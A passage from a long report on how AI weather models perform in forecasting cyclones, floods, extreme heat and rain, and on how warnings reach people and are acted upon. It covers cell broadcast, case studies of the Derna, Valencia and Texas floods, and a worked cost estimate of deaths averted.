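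The differences between the corrected AIFS, DeepMind and the NHC are small enough that they could be due to chance. All three still underestimate the winds of rapidly strengthening storms by 10 to 12 metres per second on average. These storms are among the most dangerous because people on the coast may go to bed expecting a moderate storm.

The forecasts were also worse than average in the southern hemisphere, where the corrected ones underestimated wind speeds by 5 metres per second and DeepMind's by 5.7. Storms there include those that hit Madagascar and Mozambique. Errors in the northern Indian Ocean were only about 2.4 metres per second, but even the uncorrected AIFS did fairly well there, which suggests that the year's storms were weak. The result is therefore little evidence of how the model would handle a storm as strong as Sidr.

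ECMWF introduced its own correction in August 2026, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not the AI ensemble. Local 10 therefore advised readers to stay wary of the ensemble's wind forecasts. A weather service that downloads AIFS needs to know which version it has.

Physics-based models are not clearly better at forecasting storm strength. Chalumeau and colleagues found that DeepMind's general weather models underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was within 10% of the reference. But the reference was ECMWF's own analysis, which shares the physics-based model's grid and equations. Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model had little or no skill when compared with observed winds. The physics-based models that do well on strength are specialised regional ones with fine grids, which few poor countries could afford to run. In the eastern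 Pacific in 2025, they beat DeepMind's model in forecasts more than about two days ahead.

### Storms stronger than any in training

An AI model learns from past weather, so it might fail on a storm worse than any in its training data. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of Nvidia's FourCastNet on the full dataset and another on the same data without any cyclones of Category 3 or above. Both forecast ordinary weather equally well, but when they forecast real Category 5 storms, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted much weaker ones.

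A third kind of version was trained on strong cyclones from every ocean except one. It had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that ocean, so the model could apply what it had learned about the Pacific to the Atlantic. This is encouraging for a coast that has never had a Category 5 storm, since AI models in daily use were trained on such storms elsewhere. But Sun and colleagues' result suggests that a model would underestimate a storm stronger than any on Earth in the past few decades.

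FourCastNet gives a single forecast, and newer ensembles may do better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's was larger near cyclones than globally, whereas a model that could forecast only ordinary weather well would have a smaller advantage there. They didn't remove any storms from the training data, though, so their test is easier than Sun and colleagues'.

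Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025. Four days before landfall, the NHC predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a track error of only 20 km, according to a NOAA presentation. DeepMind's model forecast the track best of the individual models. Allen and colleagues found that every system they tested underestimated Melissa's peak winds.

### Extreme rain and flash floods

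Heavy rain is harder for a global model to forecast than wind or temperature because it can fall on a very small area. Suppose a storm drops 100 mm on a town 5 km across and no rain falls around it. Averaged over a 9 km grid square in ECMWF's physics-based model, that is 31 mm, which at least indicates a wet day. Averaged over a 28 km square, the typical size in an AI model, it is 3 mm, an ordinary shower, so even a perfect forecast on that grid would not alert the town to the danger.

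AI models also learn about rain from weak data. ERA5's rainfall comes mostly from short runs of a physics-based model, not from rain gauges, so AI models trained on it learn the physics-based model's mistakes. The studies of record-breaking weather from 2026 described in this section cover temperature and wind, not rain. AI ensembles may well forecast a wet week over a large region as well as physics-based ones do, but their success with heat doesn't show that they can forecast a deadly cloudburst.

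Nowcasts, which cover the next few hours, are a better tool for flash floods. In rich countries they usually start from radar, which most of Africa lacks. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model that uses satellite images instead. It forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead, in 15-minute steps, on a 5 km grid. The paper reports that the model had more skill in regions with little data than the best high-resolution physics-based models have in the United States.

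That is a striking result for countries without radar, but it comes from the developers. A rain forecast also can't predict a flood on its own, because whether 60 mm in an hour causes a deadly flood depends on the slope, soil and drains. WMO says many AI applications for nowcasting are still in testing or pilot projects.

### Rivers without gauges

River floods develop more slowly than flash floods, and forecasters can often predict them days ahead. They usually calculate how much of the forecast rain will reach the river, using a model that engineers have adjusted to match the river's past flow. Adjusting the model requires years of records from a gauge, which many rivers in poor countries don't have.

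*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) describes how Google avoided that requirement. Google trained one AI model on records from 5,680 gauges around the world, along with the weather and features of each river basin such as its size, slope and soil. The model can then apply what it learned from rivers with gauges to similar rivers without them. It replaces the river model but still depends on a weather forecast, so if the forecast puts the rain in the wrong valley, the flood warning will be wrong too.

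To test the model on rivers without gauges, the team hid some gauges during training and then compared the model's forecasts with the hidden records. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of warnings that prove right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1. The shopkeeper's flood warnings from earlier, with 40 hits, 95 false alarms and 10 misses, score 80/185, or 0.43.

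Google's flood forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of the Global Flood Awareness System, the European Union's physics-based service, or more reliable. Google's system predicted floods that come once in five years about as well as the European system predicted floods that come once a year. Its forecasts were about as reliable in Africa and Asia as the European system's were in Europe.

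Five days is enough time to move animals, food and hospital patients. But a flood that comes once in five years is familiar to most people on a floodplain, and far from the worst they could face. The model forecasts the river's flow, so someone still has to work out which houses will flood. And since most gauges with long records are in richer countries, the test included fewer hidden African rivers than a country like Chad would want before trusting the result.

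Google has since made river forecasts public for about 100 countries. WMO ran a pilot with Google and the weather and water services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam to see how AI could add to national flood forecasts in different climates. In May 2026, WMO began a five-year project, funded by South Korea, to improve flood forecasting in selected countries. Local tests like the pilot are a better guide for Nigeria than a global average, provided the results include any false alarms.

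### Heat beyond the record

Early evidence suggested that AI models forecast record-breaking weather worse than physics-based models do. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record heat, cold and wind around the world. The AI models underestimated both the number and the intensity of records more than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast did, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have difficulty extrapolating beyond their training data.

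Two papers from October 2026 argue that the comparison was unfair because the three AI models forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's most likely temperature is 39°C, the forecast is typically off by 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. There is a 31% chance of a new record, but a model that gives only the average will forecast 39°C, with no warning of a record. Judged only on days when the record fell, this model will always be too cool, even if its averages are exactly right. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast gives one possible outcome instead of an average, so it sometimes exceeds 40°C.

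A fair test compares AI ensembles with conventional ensembles. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, testing forecasts of record heat over all the world's land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any in 1979–2017 for that place, month and time of day, so the records include unusually warm winter nights as well as deadly afternoons.

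| Ensemble | Gain over ECMWF's in forecasting records, 3 days ahead | Records above every run |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The gains are in the Brier skill score. For about two in five records, every run of ECMWF's raw ensemble was too cool. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, every run 84 hours ahead was cooler than the observed temperature.

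A statistical correction that takes little compute fixed most of those misses, but it also predicted about 40% more records than occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number. The difference matters to a city that opens cooling centres based on forecasts, because it pays for every false alarm. The AI models' advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead. For the hottest 1% of conditions, it fell from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days.

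Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles' forecasts of 2022 weather, made two to ten days ahead. The AI models beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time, and their advantage on heat grew when records were broken by wider margins. Their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records and at longer lead times. The wind results are weak evidence about cyclones, because each grid square was about 165 km wide.

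Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The first paper checked forecasts against ECMWF's daily analyses, and the second mainly against ERA5. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts from 2020, changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models. For heat, though, the AI ensembles did better with either reference.

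The case for using AI to forecast extreme heat is therefore strong, but the evidence covers only one year and only air temperature. The danger to people also depends on humidity, and neither paper includes scores for humidity forecasts.

### Where stations are few

Forecasts were already worse in poor countries before AI. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (Linsenmeier and Shrader, 2023) found that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country can be more accurate than a one-day forecast in some poor ones. Poor countries have fewer weather stations and balloons, and many are in the tropics, where much of the weather comes from small, short-lived storms that are hard to predict anywhere. The effects of these two causes are hard to separate.

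AI can reduce the part of the gap that comes from the forecast model. It can't do much about the part that comes from missing observations, because models like AIFS start from the same analysis as the physics-based models. If the analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, even a better model will start its forecast from that error.

The AI models' advantage in forecasting heat varies by region. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on overall temperature forecasts almost everywhere except a region in western Central Africa. GenCast did worse than ECMWF there and in parts of Central Africa and South America. For the most extreme heat, however, the AI models' largest gains were in Central Africa. ECMWF's ensemble had done badly there in 2022, when the region had many extremes, so the AI models had more room to improve on it. One hot year in one region can produce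 such a result by luck, and Wessel and colleagues warn against reading too much into individual places.

A shortage of weather stations also makes it harder to know whether a forecast was right. Forecasts are scored against an analysis, which relies on a short model forecast where it has no readings. Suppose a town with no thermometer reaches 44°C, but the analysis puts it at 41°C. A model that correctly predicted 44°C would then score worse than one that predicted 41°C. Wessel and colleagues found that station readings agreed with their results, but this check is weakest where stations are fewest. WMO warns that AI may do less well where observations are sparse.

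In the World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development*, Hallegatte calls the data gap between rich and poor countries immense and worries that private AI forecasts could draw money away from the public agencies that run weather stations. He advises countries to adopt new models quickly but retire old ones slowly, so that forecasters can use each to check the other for mistakes. A country with no model of its own can do this by comparing the free AI forecast with the free physics-based one and recording which was right.

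The gap in forecast quality is probably narrowing. Google's river model and its satellite nowcasts improved forecasts most where they had been poor, since there was more room to improve. But most of the direct evidence comes from global tests by developers or researchers in rich countries. A national weather service would learn more about forecast accuracy in its own country by recording its forecasts and rainfall for two seasons than from any of these tests.

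### What no weather model covers

At 08:37 on 26 August 2026, part of a glacier and the rock beneath it broke away from the Lirung massif, near Nepal's border with China. Liu, Khatri and colleagues (2026), in *RHA Report No. NP3*, used satellite images, photographs of the source area and official reports to reconstruct what followed. The mass fell from about 5,200 metres to a valley floor below 3,000 metres and dammed a river, probably for only a few minutes before the dam gave way. Chand, Kayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Bhotekoshi–Trishuli Catastrophic Flood*, estimate that the collapse and the erosion below it may have moved more than 142 million cubic metres of ice, rock and debris.

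The flood reached the border post at Rasuwagadhi at 08:44, seven minutes after the collapse. By about 13:00 it was at Mugling, more than 130 km further downstream. Nepal's official alert went out 38 minutes after the collapse, according to the headline of The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026). The flood had passed the border half an hour earlier. At its average speed of about 30 km an hour, it would have been some 15 km downstream of the border when the alert went out, and it was probably much further because it moved fastest at the start.

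By December, Nepal's government had confirmed 1,451 deaths and declared 3,915 missing people dead, a total of 5,366 that excludes deaths on the Chinese side, according to IANS's *Nepal declares 3,915 missing persons dead following devastating August floods* (2026). The missing included 623 foreigners from 19 countries, according to Reuters' *Nepal declares thousands of people who went missing in August floods dead* (2026). Rebuilding will cost more than $4.7 billion, according to Awale's *100 days after Nepal's deadly deluge* (2026). The toll is about 18 deaths per 100,000 people in Nepal, nearly five times the average annual rate in the UN's low-scoring countries.

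Jessop and colleagues reported that the torrent came too fast for Nepal's monsoon flood warnings. Rain didn't cause it, but the month before had been warmer than average, which may have helped loosen the ice. But a forecast of a warm month covers thousands of glaciers, and forecasters can't use it to identify which one will fall.

Someone could have monitored the glacier itself, but the area's existing warning system monitored glacial lakes in China. In hindsight there were warning signs. The ice sped up shortly before it fell, the meltwater had turned brown by 24 August, and cracks seem to have spread through the nearby rock. Glacial lakes are visible for years before they burst, and *Nepal floods disaster exposes blind spot in Himalayan glacier risk assessment* (Chaitanya, 2026) reports the glaciologist Miriam Jackson's view that sudden collapses are far harder to predict than floods from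 these lakes.

Detecting the collapse once it has happened looks more promising than predicting it. The falling mass shook the ground like an earthquake of more than magnitude 4, and Liu and colleagues suggest that seismometers could trigger warnings in future. If such a system had sent an alert three minutes after the collapse instead of 38, the border post would have had four minutes' warning, too little for most people there to escape. But places further downstream would have been alerted 35 minutes earlier, and Liu and colleagues think that even ten minutes' notice there could have saved many lives. The money would go on seismometers, sirens and evacuation training.

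The same applies to earthquakes and tsunamis. Nobody can predict when an earthquake will strike. Seismometers near the source can send an alert that reaches distant towns seconds before the strongest shaking, and they can warn of a tsunami minutes to hours before it lands. *Economic Losses, Poverty and Disasters 1998–2017* (Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters and UNDRR, 2018) attributed 56% of disaster deaths in those twenty years to earthquakes and tsunamis. That share depends heavily on the 2004 tsunami and the Haiti earthquake, and would be much lower in a decade without such events.

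### Hazard by hazard

The lead times below are for forecasts accurate enough to act on. The confidence ratings are judgements based on how many independent tests there are and where they took place.

| Hazard | Useful lead time | AI against physics-based models | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone track | 3 to 5 days | Beats them | High |
| Cyclone strength | 1 to 3 days | Specialised or corrected AI matches the best; uncorrected AIFS is far too weak | Fairly high, but lower for the southern Indian Ocean |
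| Heavy rain over a region | 1 to 3 days | Unsettled | Low |
| Flash floods | Up to 12 hours for the rain, less for the flood | Satellite nowcasts beat them where there is no radar | Low to moderate |
| River floods | Up to 5 days | Beats the older global system, even without gauges | Moderate, but low for the rarest floods |
| Heat, including records | 5 days, with a smaller advantage up to 10 | Beats them | High worldwide, moderate in Africa |
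| Earthquakes | Seconds, after the earthquake starts | No weather model applies | High |
| Tsunamis | Minutes to hours, after the earthquake | No weather model applies | High |
| Glacier collapse | Minutes, after the collapse | No weather model applies | High |

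## From a forecast to people who act

Forecasters can now give several days' notice of most cyclones, heatwaves and large river floods. That notice helps only if an official decides to send a warning, the warning reaches people, and they believe it. They also need somewhere to go and a way to get there. Polling suggests that all these conditions are met for about half of the people caught up in disasters.

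### Who gets a warning and who can use it

The best figures come from the World Risk Poll. For its latest round, Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories in 2025, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Warned but not ready, global poll finds*. Interviewers asked people who had been through a disaster in the previous five years whether they had received a warning before the one that affected them most, and whether they could do anything about it.

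UNDRR's *Bridging the early warning to action gap requires building resilience at home* (2026) reports that about 80% of people hit by a disaster received at least one warning, and 64% of those people were able to act on it. So out of every 100 people hit, 51 got a warning and could act on it, 29 got one but couldn't, and 20 got none.

The share of people who receive a warning and the share of those who can act on it both vary a lot between countries. Jessop and colleagues reported that 95% had received a warning in East Asia, compared with 47% in Central and Western Africa. Among people who got a warning, 48% could act on it in low-income countries, 47% in lower-middle-income countries, 75% in upper-middle-income countries and 71% in high-income countries.

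Whether warning more people or helping warned people act would do more good depends on the place. Suppose that 48% of warned people in Central and Western Africa can act, the average for low-income countries. Then only 23 of every 100 people hit by a disaster there have a warning they can use. Warning everybody would raise that to 48, while it would rise only to 35 if 75% of those already warned could act. In a lower-middle-income country that already warns 80% of people, warning everybody would raise the number from 38 to 47, while it would rise to 60 if 75% of those already warned could act.

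The poll doesn't show why people got no warning. Perhaps nobody forecast the disaster, or officials didn't pass the forecast on, or the warning never reached the village. Some of these people lived through earthquakes, which can't be predicted. Cheap forecasting would help only those who got no warning because nobody had forecast a predictable disaster.

Warning coverage seems to be improving. Gallup found in 2023 that 70% of disaster survivors had received a warning, and 38% in Central and Western Africa. The overall share was ten points higher in 2025. But the share of people interviewed who had been through a disaster in the previous five years fell from 30% in 2023 to about 20% in 2025. If people left out smaller events in 2025, the remaining events may have had better warnings, so some of the rise may not reflect better coverage.

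Of the people who heard a warning through one channel, 37% acted, compared with 51% of those who heard through two and 64% through three. The tea farmer in Rwanda heard about the coming rain from a women's cooperative, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers. But households with a radio, a television and a smartphone are usually richer than those without, and a slow river flood leaves time for more messages than a flash flood does. So a second channel would probably raise a poor family's chance of acting by less than 14 percentage points.

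Having a disaster plan and feeling able to protect one's family are associated with even larger differences in whether warned people could act. Of those with neither, 27% could act, compared with 50% of those with only a plan, 60% of those with only confidence and 83% of those with both. A plan is associated with a 23-point higher share whether or not people feel confident. But interviewers asked about confidence after the disaster, and people who had just got their families out of a flood had good reason to feel capable, so the figures for confidence probably overstate its effect.

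### A message to every phone

Cell broadcast sends warnings from phone masts to the phones around them, by the same one-way route that masts use to send the network's name. Parsons and Hamilton (2023), in *Cell Broadcast for Early Warning Systems*, explain how it differs from a text message. The sender chooses an area, which can be as small as the range of one mast, and within seconds every compatible phone there shows the message and sounds a special tone, even if the owner has silenced it. The masts can repeat the message for hours, so people who enter the area later also get it. Because each mast sends one signal however many phones are listening, an alert to a million people doesn't clog the network. However, the sender can't find out who received the message.

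In November 2026, 38 countries had fully working cell broadcast, up only one from the 37 that ITU (2025) counted at the end of 2025, though 17 more are close to finishing a system. Most of the 38 are rich. A 2018 European Union law required member states to set up phone warnings by 2022, and ITU recommends similar laws elsewhere. ITU's *Scaling Up Cell Broadcast for Last-mile Early Warning Delivery* attributes the slow spread to cost, a lack of technical knowledge, weak institutions, gaps in phone networks and slow regulators.

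No country in Africa, where the fewest people get warnings, was using cell broadcast in the third quarter of 2026. ITU was helping Mauritius become the first. Haiti's authorities have sent more than 100,000 flood alerts by location-based text message instead of cell broadcast.

Mobile networks cover 99% of the world's people, but only four in five own a phone, according to ITU's *Cell broadcast early warning system*. Cell broadcast also misses people whose phones are off or too old. Manufacturers adopted a common standard in 2012, but some older phones show alerts only if their owners turn them on, and owners of most phones can turn them off. A country that builds its system on newer 4G and 5G networks has to pay again to reach people on 2G and 3G, who are likely to be poorer. Storms can also knock down the masts.

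Parsons and Hamilton think the cell broadcast alarm may be wrong for less urgent dangers such as heatwaves, because the sound is meant to make people act immediately. Heat is one of the hazards that AI models forecast best, so a country that wants to use AI heat forecasts will also need radio, ordinary text messages and visits to older people.

Based on the poll, phone alerts could give roughly six more people in every 100 a warning they could use, raising the total from 51 to 57. Of the 20 people in every 100 who got no warning, about 15 (77%) own a mobile phone. The estimate assumes that an alert reaches all 15 and that 37% of them could act, the same share as among other people who heard through one channel. The true gain would be smaller, because some of those 15 were in disasters that nobody could have forecast.

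### Three floods that forecasters warned about

In September 2023 Storm Daniel crossed the Mediterranean to eastern Libya. The national weather service warned of extreme weather three days ahead. In the early hours of 11 September, two dams above the city of Derna burst, and the water carried whole neighbourhoods into the sea. The news site Context put the deaths at more than 4,000 and blamed a lack of warning systems and evacuation planning.

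People in Derna needed a warning that two neglected dams might fail more than they needed a better weather forecast. A Libyan hydrologist had published a paper the year before saying that the dams needed urgent maintenance. Nobody used the rain forecast to predict a dam burst, and without that step a more accurate rain forecast would not have helped. Residents also got contradictory instructions, as some officials told them to leave while others imposed a curfew. The warning chain failed at risk knowledge and again at the decision to evacuate.

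When floods struck the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024, the national weather agency had issued its highest, red warning at about 07:30. The regional government was responsible for alerting the public and could do so by cell broadcast, but it didn't send an alert until 20:11. By then water had filled streets, ground floors and underground garages. More than 200 people died in the floods. The University of Valencia had cancelled classes because of the forecast, so it was possible to act on it in time.

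The delay of more than 12 hours shows that the failure was in the decision to warn. Regional officials said in their defence that they lacked information about the ravine that flooded the worst-hit towns, and a red warning for rain over a wide area doesn't show which ravine will overflow. An AI river forecast might have supplied that information. It would not have settled who should issue the warning, and Parsons and Hamilton describe unclear responsibilities between agencies as a frequent problem in phone warning systems.

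In Texas in July 2025, a flood warning went out but many people didn't get it. On the afternoon of 3 July the National Weather Service issued a flood watch, a notice that flooding is possible, for an area that included Kerr County. At 1:14 the next morning it issued a flash flood warning, which also went to phones. A few hours later the Guadalupe River rose about eight metres in 45 minutes. More than 100 people died in the county, many of them in camps and cabins beside the river.

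Most of those people were asleep when the warning came. Phone signal was patchy, the county had no sirens along the river, and the summer camp where 27 girls and staff died didn't let campers keep phones. Even half an hour's notice would have been enough for many to walk uphill. The warning failed because many people didn't receive it, but a better forecast could also have saved lives. The forecasts on 3 July didn't show how much rain would fall on the upper river. If they had, the camps might have moved the children before dark.

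The floods in Derna, Valencia and Texas became notorious because the response failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often responses fail. But they show that responses fail in rich countries too, and that an extra day's notice would have helped much more in some of these places than in others.

### Whether false alarms wear out belief

Officials often delay a warning because they fear that people will ignore the next one if this one proves wrong. Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes kill more people in areas with more false alarms, which supports that fear. But they measured deaths rather than how people responded to warnings, and studies of what people say they did have mixed results.

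In 1996 South Carolina ordered people on the coast to leave for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998), a survey of coastal residents, found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second storm.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found something similar for tornadoes, using four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) instead found that people in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have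 protected themselves, though they too had little idea what the ratio was.

All of these surveys rely on people's memories of what they did, and counties with many false alarms differ in other ways from counties with few. An experiment avoids both problems but is artificial. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided whether to salt roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference to whether they followed the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more.

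False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but the effect is modest at the false-alarm rates typical of weather services. An official who has good reason to expect a flood shouldn't hold back a warning mainly to protect the credibility of the next one.

Whether this holds in poorer countries is uncertain, because nearly all of the research is American. Most American evacuees have a car and will still have a job when they come back. A farm labourer who loses three days' pay by evacuating for a storm that misses has a reason to stay at home next time, even if he trusts the forecaster.

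### Paying people to act before the storm

Many people who can't act on a warning lack money or transport rather than information. Aid agencies increasingly address this through anticipatory action, in which they agree in advance on a plan, a budget and the forecast that will release the money. The Red Cross visits in Madagascar were part of such a plan. In 2025 agencies used these plans 146 times in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people, UN News reported. That is an average of about 66,000 people each time.

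If a plan needs five days to move cash and food, the agency has to act on a five-day forecast. If that forecast is less reliable, the agency must either accept more wasted payouts or set a stricter trigger that misses some storms. When five-day cyclone track forecasts become as accurate as four-day forecasts used to be, the agency can pay people a day earlier with the same risk of waste. Someone still has to provide the money in advance.

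Households may also be better able to cope with disasters. UNDRR reports that the poll's score for household resilience rose by nine points in Nigeria and eight in Kenya between 2021 and 2025. The score combines savings, disaster plans, and phone and internet access. Internet access has grown across Africa, so part of the rise may come from more families being able to receive warnings rather than more being able to afford to act on them.

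### What AI can do after the forecast

Writing for the World Bank, Hallegatte argues that AI has most to offer in the "last mile" between a forecast and its users. He sees two main uses: predicting how weather will affect things people care about, such as power supplies, rivers and crops, and letting people ask questions about a forecast and get advice that fits their situation.

The Indian government's AI chatbot for farmers had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025, at over 8,000 a day in 11 regional languages, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes tools that give farmers with basic smartphones advice on crops, pests, markets and weather in their own languages. The same technology could translate a flood warning into every language spoken in a district within seconds. A mistranslated evacuation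 order could send people towards the water, so it would be safer for a weather service to have people check the standard phrases in each language beforehand, leaving only the place and time to fill in.

Forecasting local impacts is harder. A model that turns 200 mm of rain into a list of streets under water needs maps of ground height, drains and houses, and many countries lack them. Dam failures like Derna's are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from. AI can help make some of the maps. ITU, with Microsoft and other partners, uses AI and satellite images to find communities without a phone connection, so officials know where a phone alert won't work and a volunteer has to go.

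India ran the largest trial of AI forecasts sent directly to people. In the summer of 2025, its agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area, up to four weeks ahead. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* describes how researchers chose the forecast by testing seven models on nearly 60 monsoon seasons since 1965. The best two were ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. The researchers blended these with more than a century of Indian rainfall records to get probabilities for each area. The charity Precision Development then worked out the wording of the texts with farmers.

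The 2025 monsoon was a good test of the blended forecast. It reached southern India early, moved north for about a week, then stalled for nearly three weeks. The forecast predicted the pause, which farmers watching the early start would not have expected. This was useful because seed sown on the first rain can die in a long dry spell.

The Press Information Bureau reported that between 31% and 52% of the farmers surveyed said they had changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land. These are self-reports, and without a comparison group it isn't clear how many farmers would have made these changes anyway once the rains stopped. An earlier study provides stronger evidence that forecasts change what farmers do. University of Chicago researchers gave monsoon forecasts to about 250 villages and found that farmers acted differently as a result.

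Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who helps lead the Chicago group, estimates that farmers gain more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. Texting is so cheap that small gains per farmer would produce that return. If each of the 38 million farmers got five texts at half a US cent each, the texts would cost $950,000. A hundredfold return would then be $2.50 per farmer, or $5 to $8 for each farmer who acted if a third to a half did. A gain of that size is plausible for a decision about what to plant and when, though this calculation leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of the phone platform.

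India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). In September, the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents per farmer.

Unlike a family in the path of a cyclone, the Indian farmers had weeks to decide, could act with the land and seed they already had, and would lose part of a harvest at worst if the forecast was wrong. The project is therefore good evidence that cheap AI forecasts can produce the gains on ordinary days that make up most of Hallegatte's estimate, but much weaker evidence that they can save lives in a flood.

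### Five warnings instead of one

The heads of the Malawian and Norwegian weather services want to prevent conflicting warnings, which are already a problem in some countries. Hallegatte says cheap AI forecasts have multiplied parallel forecasts, warnings and advice there, causing confusion and a loss of trust. He also worries that a few bad mistakes by automatic systems could damage the credibility of official ones.

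The example of the shopkeeper by the river shows how this can happen even when every forecast is good. The weather service's warnings, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, had a relative value of 0.59. Suppose four phone apps start sending flood alerts that are just as accurate, and all five sources make their mistakes independently. If the shopkeeper moves the stock whenever any source issues a warning, almost no flood comes as a surprise, but the stock is also moved on 41% of dry days, and the relative value falls to 0.14.

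The same five forecasts are worth far more if one office combines them and warns only when at least three predict a flood. The office then catches 94% of floods and gives false alarms on fewer than 1% of dry days, which raises the relative value to 0.92.

| How the shopkeeper gets warnings | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Five sources, acts on any of them | Nearly 100% | 41% | 0.14 |
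| Five sources, one office requires three to agree | 94% | 0.9% | 0.92 |

Real forecasts tend to share errors, because most AI models start from the same few analyses of the atmosphere and learn from the same past weather. Acting on every alert would therefore do less harm than in the example, and combining the forecasts would help less. In the Indian project, researchers blended several models and the ministry sent one message, much like the office in the last row.

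It is more practical to give one body the legal authority to issue public warnings, and have apps pass those warnings on, than to ban private forecasts. A ban would be hard to enforce and would throw away useful information. The Common Alerting Protocol, an international format for emergency messages, lets the same alert appear unchanged on phones, radio, television and websites. If governments do nothing, people may choose among the warnings themselves, and a family that has gone to the shelter twice because of an app's mistakes may ignore a third alert without checking whether it is official.

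## A worked national estimate at different levels of forecast skill

Take an invented country of 20 million people where weather disasters would kill 280 people a year if nobody issued warnings. That is 14 deaths per million people, nearly twice Hallegatte's average for developing countries. A warning saves a life there only if forecasters see the event coming, the warning reaches the person, the person can act on it, and acting removes the danger. Multiplying the shares gives

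$$\text{deaths averted} = 280 \times H \times W \times A \times 0.8.$$

$H$ is the hit rate, $W$ is the share of people at risk who receive a warning when forecasters predict the event, and $A$ is the share of warned people who can act. The 0.8 is a guess at the share of the risk that acting removes. In the survey after the 1991 Bangladesh cyclone, everyone who reached a solid building survived, but people who wade to a neighbour's roof are less safe.

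$H$ starts at 0.5. $W$ starts at 0.47, the share of disaster survivors in Central and Western Africa who were warned, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *From alert to agency*. $A$ starts at 0.45, just below the same poll's figures for poorer countries. The improved values are 0.95 for $W$, as in East Asia, and 0.75 for $A$, as in upper-middle-income countries. The system costs 50 cents a person each year, or $10 million a year in total.

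| Scenario | $H$ | $W$ | $A$ | Deaths averted a year | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 24 | $420,000 |
| Better forecasts | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 38 | $260,000 |
| Better forecasts, more false alarms | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 25 | $400,000 |
| Wider reach and better response | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 80 | $125,000 |
| Both, without extra false alarms | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 128 | $78,000 |

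Better forecasts save 14 more people a year, and warnings that reach more people and get a better response save 56 more. The costs in the last two rows are too low because they leave out phone alerts, drills and shelters.

If 280 is the death toll with the present system running, the toll without it would be 306, and every estimate of deaths averted would rise by about 9%.

### Better forecasts help more where people can act

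With today's reach and response, perfect forecasts would avert 47 deaths a year. Forecasting only 30% of disasters would avert 48 if warnings reached 95% of the people at risk and 75% of those warned acted.

| Hit rate | Deaths averted, today's reach and response | Deaths averted, good reach and response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 128 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 160 |

Raising the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.8 saves 14 people in the first kind of country and 48 in the second. A government that expects to improve its alerts and shelters therefore has more reason to improve its forecasts.

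Better forecasts can also come earlier, but the formula omits this benefit because it holds $A$ constant. If the extra notice raised $A$ from 0.45 to 0.55, better forecasts would avert 46 deaths instead of 38.

### Why half the people get no warning

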